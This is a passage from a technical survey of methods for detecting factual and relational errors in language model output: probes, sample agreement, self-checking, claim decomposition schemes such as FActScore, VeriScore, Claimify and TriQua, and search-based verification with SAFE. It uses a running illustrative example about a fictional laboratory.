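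The annotator could miss errors in relations because it is told to mark the shortest possible span, "just the entity itself", and to prioritize plain fabrications over small technicalities. It is also told to count a real entity as wrong if it does not fit its sentence, so it could mark "Ortiz" in the false sentence "Deng taught Ortiz". But it could also pass over the sentence, since both names are real. The error would then be treated as correct text in training, although with a tenth of the weight of a token inside a span. The long-answer tests would leave the error out because they score only the spans the annotator marked, so the recall of about 70% is a share of the errors the annotator found.

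Obeso and colleagues say the core limitation of their approach is that many factual errors connect real entities in a false way, which leaves no single hallucinated entity to detect. Their annotator sometimes marks a longer span instead, such as "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". Such spans are a minority, since half of all spans had five tokens or fewer and 90% had no more than 13.

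The probes may still detect some false relations. Though they were trained only on facts of this kind, they also separated right from wrong solutions to mathematics problems, with an AUROC of about 0.88, so they seem to draw on a broader signal of correctness. However, earlier interpretability research found directions in the internal state that mark whether a model knows an entity. If a probe relies heavily on that signal, it would miss a false link between two well-known people. Obeso and colleagues do not report recall for relational errors, so their results do not show how well the probes detect them.

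Some wrong answers also show few detectable signs of error. In one experiment, the researchers stopped Llama-3.3-70B whenever a token's probe score passed 0.5 and had it decline the question. This cut the share of SimpleQA questions it answered from 76% to 19%, but about half of those answers were still wrong.

### Agreement between repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, samples several answers to the same prompt and checks each sentence of the original answer against them. The samples should agree on facts the model has learned and vary on those it hasn't. Because the method needs neither probabilities nor internal states, it suits commercial chatbots, whose users see only the text.

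Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared many descendants of this method on long answers, including a new set of 400 questions on chemistry, physics, biology and geography. The methods all split the answer into sentences or claims, score each one, and combine the scores. They differ mainly in how they score. The simplest compares a claim *s* with each of *m* sampled answers *y*:

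confidence(s) = (1/m) Σ η(yⱼ, s)

Here η measures whether the sampled answer supports the claim. It usually comes from a natural language inference model, a classifier that judges whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. When η measures entailment, the confidence is roughly the share of sampled answers that entail the claim.

More elaborate methods also split the samples into claims and look for the closest match, or turn each claim into a question and ask the model it several times. Others arrange claims and answers in a graph. Bouchard and colleagues found that a simple entailment check between claim and answer did at least as well as these methods, and that scoring claims generally worked better than scoring whole sentences. Removing low-confidence claims from an answer was also very effective at making it more factual.

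The Harwick account shows how this can go wrong. Suppose there are ten sampled answers and an inference model that makes no mistakes. Marco appears as Ortiz's husband in seven samples, as her brother in one, and not at all in two. The lost government contract appears in only one sample, and no sample contradicts it. The false claim that Marco is Ortiz's husband gets a confidence of 0.7, and the true claim about the contract gets 0.1. A filter that removes claims below 0.5 would keep the false claim and remove the true one.

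Measuring non-contradiction instead helps with the contract. A sample lowers a claim's score only if it conflicts with the claim, so the contract scores 1.0 even though some samples don't mention it. But the claim about the husband now scores 0.9 and still passes. Agreement between samples shows that the model is consistent, but it may be repeating the same error. This can happen in every sample if the training data contain a popular misconception, or if one relation is the usual one between two such people. A founding date is more likely to vary between samples because it has dozens of possible values.

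The measure of agreement also has to account for the direction of a relationship. "Deng taught Ortiz" and "Ortiz taught Deng" contain the same words, and a score based on general similarity of meaning would probably rate them as nearly identical. An inference model can distinguish them, but it also has to detect that "Ortiz's former student Deng" contradicts "Deng taught Ortiz."

Long text weakens the signal further. Obeso and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups:

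H = −Σ P(group) log P(group)

For Llama-3.1-8B, the method's AUROC was 0.91 on trivia questions but 0.72 on long answers. In the long answers, the method kept the text before the detail being checked and sampled ten continuations from there. A false statement in that shared text could therefore lead to further errors in all ten, an effect called snowballing. SelfCheckGPT avoids this by sampling whole new answers, but those may not mention the detail at all.

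### Rereading

The most direct way to test whether a model can spot its own errors is to ask it. Obeso and colleagues quoted a sentence from a model's answer back to it and asked whether the sentence contained a hallucination, yes or no. They used only sentences whose labeled details were either all supported or all hallucinated, which should make the task easier. The AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89 on short trivia answers but between 0.58 and 0.68 on long answers, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training the models for this task helped only a little.

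The larger of the two models did substantially better, and both are old by current standards. They also had to answer with only yes or no. A model that reasons first might do better, as models did in the recall tests by Calderon and colleagues. Obeso and colleagues suggest that adding reasoning to the training data might help.

In that experiment the models had no source to consult. *LongNovel* (2026) gives the checking model both a summary and the text it summarises. The texts are Chinese and English fiction, from 16,000 to about 100,000 tokens long. Half of the 600 test summaries contain hallucinations. Some are mistakes that occurred naturally in other models' summaries, and the rest are errors that a model inserted into human-written summaries.

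To insert a relation error, a model rewrites one sentence and leaves everything else unchanged. It either replaces a relationship, so that "His teacher called" becomes "His father called", or invents one, so that two friends become cousins. Using a vaguer word, such as changing "nephew" to "relative", does not count. This category covers ties between people, such as "Marco is Ortiz's husband". Swapped roles are entity errors, as when "A thanked B for defeating the enemy" becomes "B thanked A for defeating the enemy". A false connection like the one between Marco's hiring and the lost contract would be a causal or temporal error.

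The best models judge whether a summary contains a hallucination fairly well. At 16,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 recognised 77% of the hallucinated summaries and 80% of the faithful ones. DeepSeek-v3 recognised 93% of the faithful summaries but only 58% of the hallucinated ones, and the latter figure fell to 36% at 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek-v4-flash, however, did slightly better on the longest texts than on the shortest. The two longest lengths had only 100 summaries each, so differences of a few points mean little.

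The researchers also recorded whether a model's explanation named the actual error. By this stricter test, GPT-5.2 identified 83% of the numerical errors but only 36% of the temporal ones, where the events are real but their order is wrong. Causal errors were also among the hardest, and some smaller models identified no temporal or causal errors. *LongNovel* places relation errors between the easiest and hardest groups. A changed family tie is visible in a single word, whereas checking the order of two events requires finding both in the text. People also agreed less about temporal errors (kappa 0.82) than about relation errors (1.00), although the relation figure comes from just 14 cases.

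Two of the failures that *LongNovel* describes are entity-relationship errors that look right at a glance. In one novel, the emperor sends a general abroad with 70,000 soldiers and then leads 40,000 himself against a rebellion. The summary says he sent 70,000 and put down the rebellion. DeepSeek-v4 gave it full marks and reported no hallucination. In another novel, a woman named Chen Ying can see an object's past by touching it, but the summary gives this power to Gao Yang, the man she is talking to. Qwen3-32B rated the summary a perfect match. The number and the power are both in the source novels, but the summaries attach the number to the wrong event and the power to the wrong person.

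Models also report errors that are not there, so stricter checking does not solve the problem. At 32,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 72% of the hallucinated summaries but accepted only 61% of the faithful ones. For several sentences, the smaller GLM-4-9B gave a correction that matched the original.

### A model's own errors and those of others

Models may be less likely to flag an error in their own writing than in someone else's. A model that wrote "Deng taught Ortiz" gave that sentence a high enough probability to generate it, and may rate it as likely again when rereading it. A researcher could test for this bias by showing a model the same false sentence twice, once as part of its own earlier answer and once as someone else's work, and comparing how often it flags the error. Obeso and colleagues tested models only on their own sentences, so the poor results on long answers could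 reflect this bias, difficult facts or both.

Other results suggest that leniency toward their own text is at most part of the explanation. In *LongNovel*, models miss errors in summaries that other models or people wrote. Qwen3-32B and GLM-4-9B wrote some of the summaries and also served as checkers, but *LongNovel* gives no separate scores for how well they checked their own summaries, so the two cases can't be compared. In *HalluEntity*, the probabilities that 17 models assigned to ChatGPT's biographies were also a poor guide to the errors in them.

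Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for each of five models on that model's own answers, then applied it to the answers of the other four. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own text, so the signal that the probes read depends little on which model wrote the text. The relative size of the two models mattered more. Probes on larger models did better on text from all the models, and every probe found errors more easily in the answers of smaller models. A likely reason is that a larger model has stored facts that the smaller one got wrong, while a smaller model lacks some of the facts that a larger one gets right. The probes read a model's internal state without asking it for a correction, so a model could have this information and still tend not to correct itself.

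### Three explanations for a miss

A model may accept "Deng taught Ortiz" in its own text because it never learned who taught whom. Asking it again cannot supply the missing fact. The repeated answers may disagree, which shows that the model was guessing, or they may all give the same plausible relation, in which case the model needs outside evidence. Larger models do better, which fits this explanation because they have usually learned more.

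Alternatively, the model has the fact but does not use it, as often happened in the recall tests by Calderon and colleagues and the binding tests by Ravulapalli and colleagues. The advantage of probes over token probability also suggests that the model contains information about correctness that does not affect its choice of words. A practical test is to ask "Who taught Deng?" in a new conversation without the false sentence. If the model answers "Ortiz", it had the fact. A wrong answer is less informative because of the reversal curse.

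The third possibility is that the model judges whether the sentence sounds right without comparing it with what it knows or with the text it was given. Missing knowledge cannot explain why DeepSeek-v4 accepted the figure of 70,000 soldiers, since both figures were in the text. The wrong verdict alone does not show whether the model misread the passage, lost track of which army was which, or accepted the summary because the emperor, the soldiers and the victory were all familiar.

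Training can make models better at checking text. *LongNovel* reports that training Qwen3-8B on labeled summaries raised its average accuracy on hallucinated and faithful texts of 100,000 tokens from 48% to 76%. The training gave it no new knowledge of the test novels, so it must have learned to make better use of the text or to recognise the style of the inserted errors. Training on model-written summaries alone brought it to 71% at that length, but at 16,000 tokens it reached only 58%, compared with 77% after training on the full set. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to inserted errors.

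Making the model check smaller pieces has mixed results. Splitting the summaries into short segments and pairing each with the matching part of the novel made little difference to GPT-5.2's performance. DeepSeek-v3 caught 86% of the hallucinated summaries at 64,000 tokens, up from 38%, but it accepted only 16% of the faithful ones. A summary failed if any of its segments failed, so one false alarm was enough to reject a faithful summary.

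## Breaking a text into claims

A single verdict on a whole text, even a correct one, does not show where the error is. Most evaluators of long text therefore split it into claims, judge each one and report the share that the evidence supports. How they split the text especially affects whether they catch false relations. If a claim no longer names both people in a relation, or could refer to either of two people with the same name, the verifier may miss the error.

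### FActScore

Most later methods build on FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues presented in *FACTSCORE* (2023). It splits a biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and checks each of them against a chosen source, in their study the English Wikipedia. For an answer *y* with the set of claims A and the source C, the score is

f(y) = (1/|A|) Σ [C supports a]

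where the sum runs over the claims *a* in A, and the bracket equals 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 otherwise. This is factual precision. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers, so refusals do not count. Whole sentences would be too coarse a unit, because ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 facts on average and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts.

The definition assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source does not contradict or repeat itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, but Min and colleagues say the method does not suit nuanced or debatable subjects. Equal weight is a strong assumption even for a biography, because naming the wrong founder of a laboratory lowers the score no more than getting the founder's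 birthday wrong.

For the human study in FActScore, three systems wrote biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split the biographies into claims, and annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators then labeled each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the prompt. The total cost was about $4 per biography. When two people labeled the same text, they agreed on 88–96% of the claims, depending on the system.

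| System | Prompts answered | Claims per answer | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI, with web search | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% |

These systems are long obsolete, but the study shows how a false relation affects the score. Irrelevant claims count toward the total number of claims, so they lower the score, and some are irrelevant only because they depend on an earlier false claim. If a biography gives Ortiz a husband she never had, claims about his prizes are irrelevant. Min and colleagues also examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI and found that 13 each contradicted a single sentence in Wikipedia. One was that King James II was the grandfather of the politician William Waldegrave. According to Wikipedia, James II was the grandfather of the first Earl Waldegrave, the original holder of the title that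 William's father later held.

### One sentence split three ways

Suppose a model writes this about Lena Ortiz and the Harwick Laboratory:

> Her former teacher Paul Deng became its director in 1994 and hired her brother Marco before it lost a government contract.

The sentence has three errors. Deng was Ortiz's student, he became director in 2003, and he hired Marco after the laboratory lost the contract.

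The coarsest option is to treat the whole sentence as one claim. A careful verifier will reject it, so the sentence scores 0% with no credit for its true parts, and the verdict does not show which relation is wrong. A careless verifier may find a page that mentions everyone in the sentence and accept it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring failure. When a statement with several parts was not split, the verifier tended to accept it on partial evidence.

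Splitting too finely can be worse:

- Deng was a teacher.
- Deng became a director.
- It happened in 1994.
- Deng hired Marco.
- Marco is her brother.
- It lost a government contract.

All six claims could pass, giving the text a score of 100% despite its three errors. Deng may have taught someone, 1994 appears on any page about the laboratory's founding, and the word "before" is missing from the claims.

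A self-contained split keeps both ends of every relation:

- Paul Deng taught Lena Ortiz. (false)
- Paul Deng became director of the Harwick Laboratory. (true)
- Paul Deng became director of the Harwick Laboratory in 1994. (false)
- Paul Deng hired Marco. (true)
- Marco is Lena Ortiz's brother. (true)
- The Harwick Laboratory lost a government contract. (true)
- Paul Deng hired Marco before the Harwick Laboratory lost a government contract. (false)

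The score is 4 out of 7, or 57%, and each error is in a separate claim. The last claim has to be long because the order of two events is a relation between them, so the claim must mention both.

Decontextualisation means rewriting a claim so that a verifier can understand it without the original text, for example by replacing "her" with "Lena Ortiz" and "it" with "the Harwick Laboratory". FActScore's prompt does not do this reliably. It extracted the claim "His notable film credits include The Game" from one biography without replacing "His" with the person's name.

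Even splitting each sentence well misses relations between sentences. *VeriFact* (2025) examined 451 claims that an extractor had taken from answers by GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Some claims lacked a condition, a term of comparison or a clear reference. The extractor had also produced no claim for some links in time, cause or condition between two sentences. If the model had written "Deng hired Marco. Later the laboratory lost a government contract," such an extractor might never produce the false claim that the laboratory lost the contract after Deng hired Marco.

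### Splitting by logical form

The second split above failed because it cut through relations. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, try to split as finely as possible without doing so. They borrow their unit from Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, in which the simplest facts are that an individual has a property or that individuals stand in a relation. They add an idea from neo-Davidsonian semantics, a theory of meaning that treats events as individuals too. In this notation, "Deng became director of the Harwick Laboratory in 2003" is

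∃e [appointment(e) ∧ appointee(e, Deng) ∧ workplace(e, Harwick Laboratory) ∧ year(e, 2003)]

which reads: there was an event *e*, it was an appointment, the person appointed was Deng, and so on. Each part is a property or a relation between two things, and the shared *e* holds them together. Ordinary sentences have no such variable. A decomposer has to name the event again in each claim, as in "Deng's appointment as director was in 2003", or the date comes loose.

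Wanner and colleagues split 21 sentences by hand in this way and used them as examples in the prompt for a GPT-3.5 model. To compare decomposers, they introduced DecompScore, the average number of claims per text that the original sentences support. On 6,000 biographies by 12 models, their method scored 42.3, FActScore's prompt scored 31.7, and a prompt from the WiCE project that splits text into larger pieces scored 20.0. PredPatt, a system that applies fixed grammatical rules, scored 29.2. It turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", and the original sentences supported only 86% of the claims it produced.

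DecompScore can show that a method invents few claims and produces many valid ones, but not whether those claims preserve the relations in the original text. "Deng was a teacher" earns a full point because it follows from "her former teacher Paul Deng". The other fragments that hid the errors in the Harwick sentence also earn full points. DecompScore doesn't penalise repetition either. Wanner and colleagues noticed that FActScore's prompt often yields a series of claims that each add one detail to the one before. This makes errors harder to locate because every later claim repeats the earlier details.

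There is also no obvious point at which to stop splitting a text. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits into one claim about each state, but could be split further, down to "California exists". Their criteria for a good split do not include how fine it is. Core, a later filter, removes repeated and trivial claims after extraction.

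### Keeping only verifiable claims

The opposite approach is to extract less. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE, a successor to FActScore with an added rewriting step, extracted claims from everything, including figures of speech. From a child-friendly explanation of why beetroot is red, it extracted "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape." It split a sentence about a museum into four claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. A false statement split this way can count as several errors.

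A claim in VeriScore describes a single event or state, with whatever modifiers a reader needs to identify it, such as a place, a time or a relative clause. A reliable source must be able to confirm or refute it, which excludes opinions, advice, hypothetical cases and personal experiences. The extractor reads one sentence at a time, along with up to three sentences before it, one after it, and the question if there was one. It resolves pronouns in the same step. VeriScore deliberately keeps some claims long because splitting them would lose their meaning. Song and colleagues give the example that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct.

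Three raters compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's on texts ranging from biographies to Reddit posts and fiction, and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments (93%). Their criterion was the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, so the result shows that VeriScore filters better, but not that it preserves relations better. VeriScore found 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's biographies and 0.03 in its creative writing, which shows that the filter responds to the type of text.

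Keeping modifiers attached helps with false relations, since "Deng became director of the Harwick Laboratory in 1994" stays a single claim and the date stays tied to the appointment. But if only the year is wrong, the whole claim counts as false. The strict filter also leaves out some verifiable details, so an evaluator cannot count errors in them. In tests by Metropolitansky and Larson, VeriScore's claims covered only 56% of the verifiable details in web-based answers, compared with 87% for SAFE's.

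### Adding enough context to identify someone

Resolving pronouns does not help when two people share a name. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give the example of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. If a biography credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships, a decomposer may produce "Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships", and a page about another Ann Jansson can seem to confirm it. "Paul Deng has a doctorate in chemistry" has the same problem, so every claim in a biography that merges the director with the chemist can look true on its own.

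Adding every known detail would identify the right person but create other problems. A claim that also gave Jansson's club and date of birth would be unambiguous, but few documents about her career will mention her birthday, and the claim would fail if the birthday were wrong. Gunjal and Durrett therefore set two conditions for what they call a molecular fact. It must have the same meaning on its own as it had in the text, and among all the rewrites that achieve this, it should be the one that the largest number of documents fully support:

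m* = argmax |E(m)|

where *m* ranges over the possible rewrites and E(m) is the set of documents that support *m* in full. By this rule "the Swedish footballer" is better than the birthday. In practice nobody can count all the documents, so they approximate the rule with two prompts. One asks GPT-4 whether it knows of several people with the name and what kind of detail would tell them apart, such as a profession. The other adds that detail to the claim.

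They tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people with namesakes. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and the supporting document was about the right person. They also judged 25 of the rewritten claims by hand.

| Form of the claim | Correct verdicts | Correct on unsupported claims | Minimal, by hand | Still ambiguous, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 68.7% | 22.4% | – | – |
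| Simple rewriting | 76.2% | 33.6% | 16% | 28% |
| SAFE's rewriting | 73.4% | 31.9% | 24% | 76% |
| Molecular | 74.7% | 38.8% | 52% | 24% |

Every kind of added context helped. Simple rewriting led to the most correct verdicts overall, while molecular facts did best on unsupported claims and usually added less text. Even so, the verifier judged fewer than four in ten unsupported claims correctly, so decontextualisation reduces confusion between namesakes but doesn't eliminate it. Molecular facts also depend on GPT-4 having information about the namesake, which is least likely for obscure people, and assume that only one name in each claim is ambiguous.

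In a separate test, Gunjal and Durrett measured the harm from adding too much to a claim. They generated evidence that supported every fact in a ChatGPT answer except one, then looked for claims that failed only because the rewriting had added the unsupported fact. Needless additions caused this in 1.7% of claims with SAFE's rewriting and 9.6% with the simple prompt. A biography with dozens of claims is likely to get a few such false verdicts.

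*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) addresses the same conflict at the checking stage. Decomposition isolates one fact and decontextualisation puts others back in, so it may be unclear which part a verifier should judge. The paper's method gives both versions to the verifier, which judges the short claim and uses the longer one only to interpret it. For "Paul Deng, the director of the Harwick Laboratory, has a doctorate in chemistry", the verifier would check whether he has the doctorate and use his job only to identify him.

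### Leaving ambiguous sentences out

All these methods assume that the text has one correct reading. Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, allows for the possibility that it does not. It takes a question and an answer, splits the answer into sentences, and sends each sentence with some of its surroundings through three stages:

1. Selection. A model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable and removes the parts that are not.
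2. Disambiguation. The model looks for words with an unclear reference, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows several readings. If a group of readers would probably agree on one reading, it rewrites the sentence accordingly. Otherwise it discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts.
3. Decomposition. The model turns what remains into self-contained claims and puts any context it has inferred in square brackets.

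Claimify would keep the sentence "Deng hired Marco after he became director" only if the surrounding text made clear who "he" was. Discarding sentences that remain ambiguous avoids marking a text wrong because of a misreading, but it also leaves any false relations in those sentences uncounted. Depending on the model, Claimify discarded between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences because it couldn't resolve the ambiguity.

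Metropolitansky and Larson compared methods on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, using GPT-4o to extract the claims. In the table, coverage is a macro F1 score that is higher when a method includes verifiable details and leaves out unverifiable ones. DnD is the decomposer from *DnDScore*.

| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Coverage | Claims with adequate context |
|---|---|---|---|
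| Claimify | 99.0% | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 62.5% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 57.3% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 56.2% | 78.4% |

The last column comes from a test of decontextualisation. The researchers checked each claim twice, as extracted and with all the available context added. The claim failed if the two verdicts differed, or if the evidence found for the extracted claim did not support the version with context. In one example, a text calls a man named Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, and the extracted claim is "Miller has been described as an architect." A search could find a John Miller who designs buildings, and the extracted claim would then be supported by evidence about the wrong man.

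Claimify's clear advantage is in coverage. Its lead in adequate context was about two percentage points with Google Search, and with Bing it did not significantly outperform VeriScore. Removing the disambiguation stage lowered coverage from 83.7% to 75.9% but did not significantly change the adequate-context results, so the experiment does not show that discarding ambiguous sentences prevents mistaken identities. GPT-4o did most of the judging, although the researchers agreed with 97% of its coverage labels in a sample of 80 sentences.

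Missing dates remain a problem. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" contains no ambiguous word, but whether it is true depends on the period. Claimify may accept the sentence, and Metropolitansky and Larson point out that discarding every sentence without a date would leave little to check.

### Triples and their qualifiers

A decomposer can also produce triples instead of sentences. *RefChecker* (2024) extracts triples of subject, relation and object, and checks whether a reference text supports each one, contradicts it or does neither. Triples suit role errors well because swapping two names produces a different triple.

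Katwe and colleagues use triples to score summaries. Their Relation Hallucination Index starts with a parser, a program that identifies the subject and object of each verb. The extraction reduces verbs to their basic form, recovers the actor from passive sentences, marks negation and skips reporting verbs such as "said". It then compares three sets of triples: those from the article, those from a human reference summary and those from the summary under test. The index is

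RHI = 1 + (EF + PH)/2 − (OF + NH + LF + LH)/4

and higher is better. EF measures the overlap of all three sets, and PH the overlap of the summary with the reference. OF rises with triples that the summary shares with the article but not with the reference. NH is the share of the summary's triples found in neither, and LH rises as the summary leaves out more of the article's triples. LF appears to be the corresponding term for the reference, but as printed it equals 0.5 even for a summary identical to the reference.

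On 400 short news summaries, the older model BART scored 0.72 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.68. This gap is hard to interpret as a difference in faithfulness, because a true relation from the article lowers the score if the human summariser left it out, and a relation that the human invented raises the score if the model repeats it. Matching also depends on wording, so "Deng led the laboratory" would not match "Deng directed the laboratory". Nearly half of GPT-3.5's triples matched neither the article nor the human summary, compared with 9% of BART's, but some of them may be paraphrases. Katwe and colleagues did not compare the index with human judgments, and they report BART's normalised score as 0.721 in one table and 0.691 in another, where the model T5 scores higher.

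The extraction also loses relations that matter in a biography. It skips verbs whose subject is a pronoun, so "he hired Marco" yields no triple for the hiring. It keeps only nouns, names, verbs and adjectives, so it drops years written as numbers. A summary that swapped the dates of the laboratory's founding and Deng's appointment would get the same score as a correct one.

Flat triples have trouble with dates even when the extractor keeps them. Suppose a decomposer reduces the correct history to (Ortiz, founded, laboratory), (Deng, became director of, laboratory), (laboratory, had a milestone in, 1994) and (laboratory, had a milestone in, 2003). A text with the two dates exchanged yields the same four triples. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, avoid this by attaching qualifiers to the triple they modify, which is the notation that the Harwick triples have used from the start.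 A qualifier can hold a time, place, cause or sequence, but it cannot modify another qualifier. Part of the Harwick sentence becomes

(Deng, became director of, Harwick Laboratory) – (date, 1994)
(Deng, hired, Marco) – (before, loss of the government contract)

The verifier reads each line as a whole but marks which part is wrong. The basic triple and each qualifier then count as separate units, and the score is the share of distinct units that the evidence supports. Each of the two lines above has one correct unit out of two, whereas a method that judged each line as a single claim would score 0 out of 2 lines correct.

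Liu and colleagues compared their scores with human FActScores for 157 ChatGPT biographies. With the largest Qwen model they tested, TriQua's average error was 0.082, compared with 0.085 for RefChecker's flat triples and 0.090 for VeriScore. Counting a triple and its qualifiers as one claim raised TriQua's error to 0.092. These gaps are small, and the human scores rely on FActScore's own way of splitting text, which favors methods that count facts similarly. Flat triples did noticeably worse in answers about more abstract subjects, such as psychology and virology, where 92.9% of RefChecker's triples followed from the text, compared with 98.5% of TriQua's facts.

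### How much the split changes the score

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues scored the same 6,000 biographies with the same verifier, changing only the decomposer. The average FActScore was 24.1% with PredPatt and between 33.0% and 35.3% with the other methods. FActScore's own prompt gave the highest average.

The differences were larger for individual models. Even without PredPatt, GPT-4's score ranged from 51.1% to 56.1%, a wider gap than its 3.7-point lead over ChatGPT with FActScore's prompt. Scoring GPT-4 with the finest split and ChatGPT with FActScore's prompt would have ranked ChatGPT higher, at 52.2%. With PredPatt, GPT-4 came third, behind ChatGPT and the much weaker Alpaca 65B. Removing claims that the original sentence did not support raised ChatGPT's score from 52.2% to 59.9%, although the data included refusals, which may account for some of the rise. Wanner and colleagues recommend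 this filter because it keeps false claims added during decomposition from counting against the model that wrote the text.

People do not agree on one correct split either. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, and ChatGPT produced more claims for 48 of those 66. In *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024), Zhang, Fan and colleagues had annotators split 500 Chinese answers into 4,956 claims. They trained a small Llama model on 350 of these answers, and it reached an F1 of only 64 when they counted close matches in wording. A low score does not always mean a bad split, since different wording can be equally good.

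Other researchers found that decomposition errors had little effect. In *VetScore* (2026), 11 of 120 segments from answers about veterinary medicine had a faulty split. Correcting the faults changed the scores of those segments by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 over all 120. Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 claims by hand and found one that misrepresented the answer and 13 that a reader could not understand without context. These checks show that a current model can follow one set of splitting rules accurately, which is consistent with the results of Wanner and colleagues, who compared different rules.

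Splitting may not be worthwhile for short statements. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that checking the parts of a claim instead of the whole barely changed GPT-4's accuracy and cost two to four times as much. When Liu and colleagues supplied the evidence along with each claim, their largest Qwen model reached an F1 of 86.2 on whole claims, 85.9 on claims split with TriQua, and less with VeriScore and RefChecker. After splitting, one wrongly rejected part was enough to reject a true claim.

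Weaker verifiers seem to benefit more from splitting claims. In *CREDENCE* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters gained 25.8 percentage points from splitting complex scientific claims, but only 0.2 points from splitting simple ones. The evidence also has to match each piece. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on a set of rumours when each piece came with its own evidence. Repeating the same evidence for every piece brought almost no gain on the rumours and lowered F1 by 0.07 on another dataset.

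## Checking a claim against evidence

After splitting a text into claims, an evaluator writes a search query for each claim, retrieves passages and uses a verifier to check whether they support the claim. A claim that states a false relation between two entities can still pass, even if the split kept both names in it.

### From query to verdict

The simplest search query for checking a claim is the claim itself. A search method that ranks passages by shared words ignores word order, so the false claim "Paul Deng taught Lena Ortiz" returns the same passages as the true claim "Lena Ortiz taught Paul Deng". The verifier alone has to determine who taught whom.

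Suppose the search returns two passages. One comes from a history of the laboratory: "In 2003 Ortiz handed over to her former student Paul Deng." The other comes from a conference programme: "Teaching in the laboratory, a discussion with Lena Ortiz and Paul Deng." The history contradicts the claim, but the verifier has to infer from "former student" that Ortiz was the teacher. The programme contains both names and the word "teaching", but no information about who taught whom. If the search finds only the programme, the correct verdict is that the evidence is insufficient, but a verifier that relies on matching words will answer "supported".

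*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) describes how the automatic version of FActScore checks a claim. The system retrieves the five most relevant Wikipedia passages, puts them before the claim, and adds the question "True or False?" It then takes whichever of those two words appears first in the model's reply as the verdict. The model does not have to identify the sentence that states the relation.

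In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a verifier with one billion parameters and sorted its mistakes on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labeled against a supplied document. On general claims, its most common error was accepting a claim because the wording overlapped with the document's, which happened in 5.3% of all examples. In 4.6%, it failed to combine information from several sentences. A larger model might make different mistakes. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on the same benchmark, and most verdicts required only finding a matching passage. They kept only the explanations that led to the right verdict, which removed about 21% of the examples, probably including many hard ones. Even so, a verifier can probably score well on this benchmark without being good at checking relations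 that span several sentences.

Two recent methods address the problem directly. *CoVer* (2026) adds a second check whenever the first verdict is "supported". This check rejects evidence that is about a different entity or time, or that is merely related to the claim, so it should reject the conference programme. *A Graph-based Verification Framework for Fact-Checking* (2025) turns both the claim and the evidence into triples, so swapped roles produce a mismatch. Each entity in the claim must match a single entity in the evidence that satisfies all of its relations. This would also distinguish the two Paul Dengs, because no one person in the evidence both directs the laboratory and has the chemistry doctorate. As with other triple matching, different wording, such as "her former student" and "taught", could prevent a match.

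### SAFE

Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). It uses Google Search instead of a fixed source. After splitting the answer, it takes each claim through four steps:

1. Revision. A model decontextualises the claim.
2. Relevance check. The model decides whether the claim is relevant to the question and drops it if not.
3. Repeated search. The model writes a query, and SAFE keeps the text snippets from the top three Google results. By default it does this five times per claim.
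4. Verdict. The model judges whether the collected snippets support the claim.

Repeated searches could help check relations, since one query can look for Deng's education and another for Ortiz's students. But Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* that the searches often return the same snippets. In one example, SAFE checked the true claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. Its searches kept returning a line that gave the film "75 wins & 50 nominations" across all awards, followed by a mention of the Academy Awards. SAFE made its own entity-relationship error by attributing all 50 nominations to the Academy Awards, and so rejected the claim.

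Snippets also leave out context. SAFE rejected the true statement that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays, although several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support it. Some of the snippets ended with Google's note "Missing: career plays", which lists query words absent from a page. A model can mistake this note for evidence against the claim. Zhao and colleagues also consider the relevance check unnecessary. They saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they examined, and Song and colleagues had found that the check removes relevant claims.

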